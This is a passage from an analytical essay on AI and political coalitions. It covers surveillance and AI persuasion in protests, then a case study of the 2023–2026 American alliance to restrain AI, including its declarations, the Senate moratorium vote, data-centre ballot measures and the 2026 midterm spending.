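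Arrests like these target the people a protest most depends on. In the second of Granovetter's towns, all ten people march because Ana goes first. If the police arrest her that morning, Ben sees nobody on the street and stays home, and so does everyone after him. The ruler used to have trouble working out who Ana was, but with a record of who attended the last three protests, he can make a fairly good guess.

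The technology doesn't have to be advanced to be dangerous. Chinese police selected Uyghurs for detention in Xinjiang using a system that collected data with sophisticated cameras but applied simple rules. Sania and colleagues found weak oversight and widely shared databases in democracies too, although Amsterdam scrapped its welfare-fraud system after audits found bias. They relied on public sources about six systems and looked for features that enable abuse before those that prevent it, so their comparison can identify risks but can't show how common they are.

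### Who can use the tools first

The evidence is uneven, and the most alarming claims are mostly still forecasts.

| Use of AI | What researchers have observed | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting common statements | Small groups in the UK moved about eight points closer together | Rival organisations form alliances sooner than they otherwise would |
| Persuasive conversations | Opinions shift by about 13 points, and most of the shift fades within months | AI talks enough members out of an alliance to break it |
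| Fake crowds | Operators use AI, but the best-studied earlier campaign had no detectable effect | Swarms make groups believe that they are alone or that their allies hate them |
| Facial recognition | Less local unrest in China, and arrests before protests in Moscow | Surveillance prevents a national uprising |

The ruler's advantage in control is clearest in the last row. Only a state can connect cameras to passport records and send police to people's homes, and it can do so on one person's order. An alliance can't acquire anything similar. In Moscow, the authorities used cameras already installed in stations against protesters.

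AI mediators and persuaders are more evenly available. A small charity can run a model that argues as well as a ministry's. But the companies that build the best systems can decide which positions those systems will argue for, so, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues observe, equal access for users could still leave suppliers with a great deal of influence. If the power-seeker is one of those suppliers, or can give one orders, the alliance's mediator may stop working.

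Uniting groups also takes longer than dividing them. The machine writes its statement in seconds, but the churches then have to consult their congregations and the unions their branches. The Israeli and Palestinian activists took four months to agree on five demands. A ruler who wants to divide such groups needs nobody's agreement and can try a new message every hour.

An AI mediator could even make it easier to split a coalition. To find a compromise, the mediator privately asks each group what it wants most and what it could accept. Anyone who obtained those answers would know what to offer each member to leave. If the casino company had them, it would learn on the first day that the shopkeepers care mainly about the shops and restaurants.

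To guard against a biased mediator, the organisers of the Israeli–Palestinian project had representatives of each side check the questions and drafts, and they used no AI in the final vote. An alliance could also run the model on its own computers and delete the private answers afterwards. These precautions take time, so groups that expect to need a common limit on power would do better to draft it before anyone has broken it.

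## A current case: the American coalition to restrain AI, 2023 to 2026

Americans who want to restrain AI have been drafting common texts since 2023. Their alliance began with scientists and company heads and has grown to include trade unions, evangelical churches, progressive campaigners and some of President Trump's best-known supporters. The latest text is about 40 times as long as the first, although the texts should have become shorter if more diverse coalitions agree on less.

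The Center for AI Safety released the first statement, the *Statement on AI Risk*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, then released the *Statement on Superintelligence* and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

| | Statement on AI Risk | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2023 | October 2025 | March 2026 |
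| Length | 22 words | 30 words | About 880 words |
| Content | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 33 principles, including that ban |
| Signatories | Mostly scientists, professors and heads of AI companies | Scientists, religious leaders, celebrities and politicians of left and right | Unions, churches, parents' groups, campaigners of left and right, scientists |
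| Signatures | Several hundred at its release | 71,390 by July 2026 | 908 people and 313 organisations by December 2026 |

The totals for the last two aren't comparable, because the public could sign the 2025 statement, while the institute invites organisations and prominent people to endorse the declaration. Dawn counted 34 principles, but the published text has 33.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the 2023 sentence, which contained no demand that anyone stop anything. The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, lists researchers from their companies among the signatories of the 2025 statement, but none of the three men. It also lists Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

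The organisers of both short statements wrote that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many people shared their concern. A signature is weak evidence of commitment, though. In 2023 Elon Musk signed an earlier letter from the institute, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and then started his own AI company.

### Does the declaration contradict the claim?

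The declaration's length contradicts the simplest version of the argument, in which diversity always makes a platform short. A minimal shared platform can be long if the members agree about many things, as these members did. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that 94 per cent of those at the meeting that approved the declaration supported even its least popular position.

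They were specific about some subjects and vague or silent about others.

| Subject | What the signatories agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Companies must test chatbots for harms such as encouraging suicide before releasing them | Who runs the tests |
| Company executives | Criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or prohibited systems aimed at children | What counts as catastrophic |
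| Legal status of AI | No AI system may become a legal person | Little |
| Wealth from AI | People should share it broadly | Whether through taxes, wages or ownership |
| Oversight | Independent bodies with power to prohibit systems | Whether states or the federal government should create them |
| China | Nothing | Whether to cooperate or compete |
| Data centres | Nothing | Whether and where to build them |

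Some members added their own demands or comments. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation, published a supplement with eight demands, including stronger rights to bargain collectively. When the Project Liberty Institute signed, it noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). Signatories didn't have to accept every word, since the Future of Life Institute's original copy records only that they agree with "the spirit" of the principles.

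Some of the length may come from logrolling. Denying legal personhood to machines presumably matters most to religious conservatives, and breaking up monopolies to progressives, but neither demand does much harm to the other side, so the trade would be easy. Given the 94 per cent figure, however, sincere agreement probably explains more of the text than trading does.

The institute's poll of 1,004 likely voters supports the same conclusion. It offered two descriptions of the future. In the first, humans stay in charge and companies answer for harm, while the second has fast development with few rules. Among Kamala Harris voters, 89 per cent chose the first, as did 73 per cent of Trump voters. That description also included protecting children, privacy and relationships, so its wide support is unsurprising. Voters might divide much more over a bill that raised prices or delayed a medicine.

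### Who wrote it, and whom they left out

*“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the declaration came out of several workshops. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, then invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans to finish it. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. Nguyen places this meeting in early January 2026, but the original copy of the declaration gives 26–28 January.

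The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to dominate such events because of their size and money. In 2017 the institute had invited people from the industry, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the 23 principles that resulted.

Leaving the companies out probably made a long text much easier to write. A group that needed Altman's signature would have struggled to agree on prison for executives, much as the fairground groups couldn't agree on a figure while they needed the shopkeepers. The alliance became more politically diverse but lost the members most opposed to its demands. AI systems also improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, and public concern grew, so three texts can't show how much it mattered who was invited.

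The participants believed the alternative to cooperating was terrible. Javorsky kept hearing that unless they got AI right, they would never get to argue about everything else. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, who helped draft the text, had a more tactical reason. She said her union could put only limited pressure on legislators, but they would be nervous if several unions, churches and some people from the other party made the same demand. Studies of lobbying alliances partly support her view, at least on issues the public is watching.

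### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September 2026 the institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in a Washington ballroom for nearly 300 people. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, spoke first, and Bannon followed. The other speakers included union leaders, Republican and Democratic members of Congress, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and a former Anthropic researcher.

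Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of AI company leaders, but NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) found little sign that they agreed on what to do about it. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president to pause advanced AI, and he was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026) reported that Bannon also thought Congress would take too long to pass a law, so he wanted Trump to act by executive order.

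Existing China policy lies between the two men's positions, so almost any change would please one and annoy the other. Both camps could support the declaration because it doesn't mention China, but for the same reason it can't help a president who has to decide what to offer at a summit.

The method of restraining AI matters just as much for the concentration of power. In May more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. This would restrain the companies but also give one official a great deal of control over them. The declaration opposes deciding AI's role in society by "unilateral corporate or government decree". Bannon could reply that an elected president has democratic support. Sanders, who called Trump's ignorance of AI embarrassing, would probably not trust him with the decision.

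### The Senate vote of July 2025

The alliance won its clearest victory before two of the three texts existed. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill, and the House passed the bill before most opponents had noticed the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said she hadn't known it was there. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the resistance that followed, which ranged from Sanders and union leaders to Bannon and religious conservatives.

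Opponents of the moratorium could all support deleting it without agreeing on what was wrong with it. Seventeen Republican governors defended the powers of their states. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to save a new law protecting children. Some senators feared that their states would lose federal internet grants, according to Axios (2025). Demand Progress (2025), which led more than 140 groups against the moratorium, blamed "Big Tech billionaires".

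Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, won over Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, by offering to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws. She withdrew her support after Bannon and others complained to her office. MeriTalk quotes her as saying the wording could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed removing the moratorium altogether, and on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

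That total exaggerates the alliance's strength. Everyone knew by then that the moratorium had lost, and even Cruz voted to remove it, as PBS noted. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat was opposed, four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled, so Blackburn may have been the fourth. The alliance did survive a good offer to Blackburn, a member it could hardly do without, because other members found out about the offer in time to object.

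The coalition then had to defend the result. Trump again called for a ban on state AI rules that autumn. By December he was preparing an executive order against them, according to Common Dreams' *Hakeem Jeffries Pilloried for Putting Pro-Industry Democrats on AI Policy Task Force* (2025). An executive order has narrower legal force than an act of Congress but does not need a Senate vote.

### Data centres on the ballot

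Local campaigns against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, closely resemble the town's fight against the casino. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise or the loss of farmland. In Memphis, Black-led groups have fought pollution from a site owned by Musk's xAI.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They favoured restrictions in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters sided against the developments and that citizens had started more than half of the measures. One campaign group estimated that companies and their allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

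These results show that people with different grievances can agree on a specific decision even when somebody spends heavily to prevent it. They don't show that the same voters support the declaration, since a person worried about an electricity bill may never have thought about superintelligence.

The practical effect is smaller than one would expect from the score of 40 to 1. Many measures cover only sites above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or expire after a set period, such as 180 days, and state law often protects approved projects. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* found that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. The industry expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. The National Law Review adds that limits on new sites may make existing ones more valuable, so companies that built early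 could gain from a campaign that makes it harder for rivals to build.

### The 2026 midterms

On the same day, Americans elected a new Congress. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counted $72.3 million in spending by political committees focused on AI, including $44.4 million from those favouring restraint. That total excludes Musk, who according to Capital B spent $474 million, mostly to help Republicans and candidates friendly to AI.

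| Spending network | Where its money came from | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors and OpenAI's president | Backed candidates who oppose strict rules | Lost all three competitive general-election races it picked, won in safe seats and one other |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Backed supporters of AI rules in both parties | Its four Democrats won, four of its five Republicans lost |
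| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Attacked candidates they considered close to the industry | All their targets lost |

Party seems to explain the results in the table better than AI does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, and nine of the ten candidates whom Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance attacked were Republicans, so the table is not clear evidence of a triumph for supporters of restraint. Public First's results are more informative because it promoted the same cause in both parties, and its winning candidates were mostly Democrats. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

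The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance also opposed, doesn't fit that explanation, but many other things could have decided a single race. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice, though people can call an issue important without changing their vote because of it.

The groups favouring restraint also have incompatible strategies. Public First wants both parties to adopt the cause. Its more populist allies want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry, and they want to make the industry's money, including Anthropic's, politically toxic. If the populists succeed, conservatives in the alliance may, like Bersatu's supporters in Malaysia, agree with the common demand but be unwilling to put their partners in power.

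### The companies ask for rules too

Some of the people the organisers kept out of New Orleans have since asked for restraint themselves. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, days before the assembly, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him.

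Trump answered that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail needed was a strong and intelligent president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argued that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. He wanted companies, not Congress, to police safety. Johnson sees a Chinese lead as the worst outcome, so warnings about uncontrolled AI give him little reason to join an alliance that would slow American companies.

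In November Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge is plausible because large companies can afford tests and lawyers that a new competitor can't.

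But the companies would also have reason to want a law if they were sincerely afraid. A company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, and a rule for all of them removes that disadvantage. Either motive would lead them to support a law, so we can't infer the motive from their support. The details of the law they support are better evidence, because a waiting period mainly restrains whoever is ahead, while expensive paperwork mainly restrains whoever is behind.

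The alliance is suspicious of AI companies, and one of the declaration's principles is that they must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. Amodei opposes a general pause, while the declaration's signatories want superintelligence banned until it meets their two conditions. Bannon welcomed the companies' change of tone, telling *Scoop* that "the Oligarchs" had finally had to admit they had lied (Curi, 2026).

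### Objections from left and right

Critics on the left object to Sanders's choice of allies. Joseph Kishore, in the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), accuses Sanders and the union leaders of making the far right respectable. One of the speakers was Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally near the White House that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Kishore also points out that the Future of Life Institute, whose speakers denounced oligarchs, received $10 million from Musk in 2015 and about $665 million in cryptocurrency from another billionaire in 2021.

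Critics on the right complain that liberals are using conservatives as cover. Their main target is Humans First, a campaign group that grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety. Its early money came from Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz financed. A conservative publisher told readers that the group was repackaging regulation to sell it to the right. Sacks called it "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

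Kremer, who now runs Humans First, replied that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she was worried about chatbots harming children. Sanders answers the general charge by saying that regulating AI is neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. Neither of them addresses Kishore's worry about what Bannon and Kremer might do with the respectability they gain. The charge that the movement is artificial is hard to reconcile with the local ballots, where citizens started most of the measures.

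Humans First also shows how hard it is to put such people in one organisation. In March 2026 it held a cross-party meeting in a New York church hall, where Spitfire News observed that the organisers largely avoided divisive subjects. A month later it became a conservative group. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the original plan "just wasn't going to work", because left and right use different language and work in different ways. Members of the wider alliance have kept their own organisations, so they only have to sign the same text or appear at the same event.

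### What the alliance has passed, and what could split it

Apart from local limits on data centres, the alliance has stopped more than it has enacted. California passed two significant laws in 2025, one making AI companies disclose their safety procedures and the other requiring chatbots to have safeguards against suicide. But Democrats control California, so those laws needed no help from conservatives. In Washington, Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence is still only a bill. According to Democracy Now!, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI regulation in May 2026 after technology executives reportedly warned him against it. His June order set up only a voluntary arrangement for the government to see new models before release.

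The assembly's organisers are now concentrating on state laws. In September they launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations to work on the legislative sessions that begin in January 2027. State laws suit a divided alliance fairly well, because conservatives in Texas and progressives in California can each pass the measures they prefer. They are much less useful against superintelligence, because a company can train its models in whichever state has the weakest rules.

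Members can also make separate deals. Weingarten's union has already reached an agreement with Microsoft to protect students' data. It may be a good agreement, but it gives the union less reason to fight for the other members' concerns.

A bigger offer would be a federal law that protects children in exchange for cancelling state AI laws. Blackburn said in 2025 that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own on children's safety and privacy, which suggests she might accept such a trade. Parents' groups would get much of what they want, while unions and opponents of superintelligence could lose the state laws they are counting on. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, told Curi before the assembly that she would not accept a good child-safety law in exchange for a bad AI law. Congress could still make the trade if enough members thought other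 parents would accept it.
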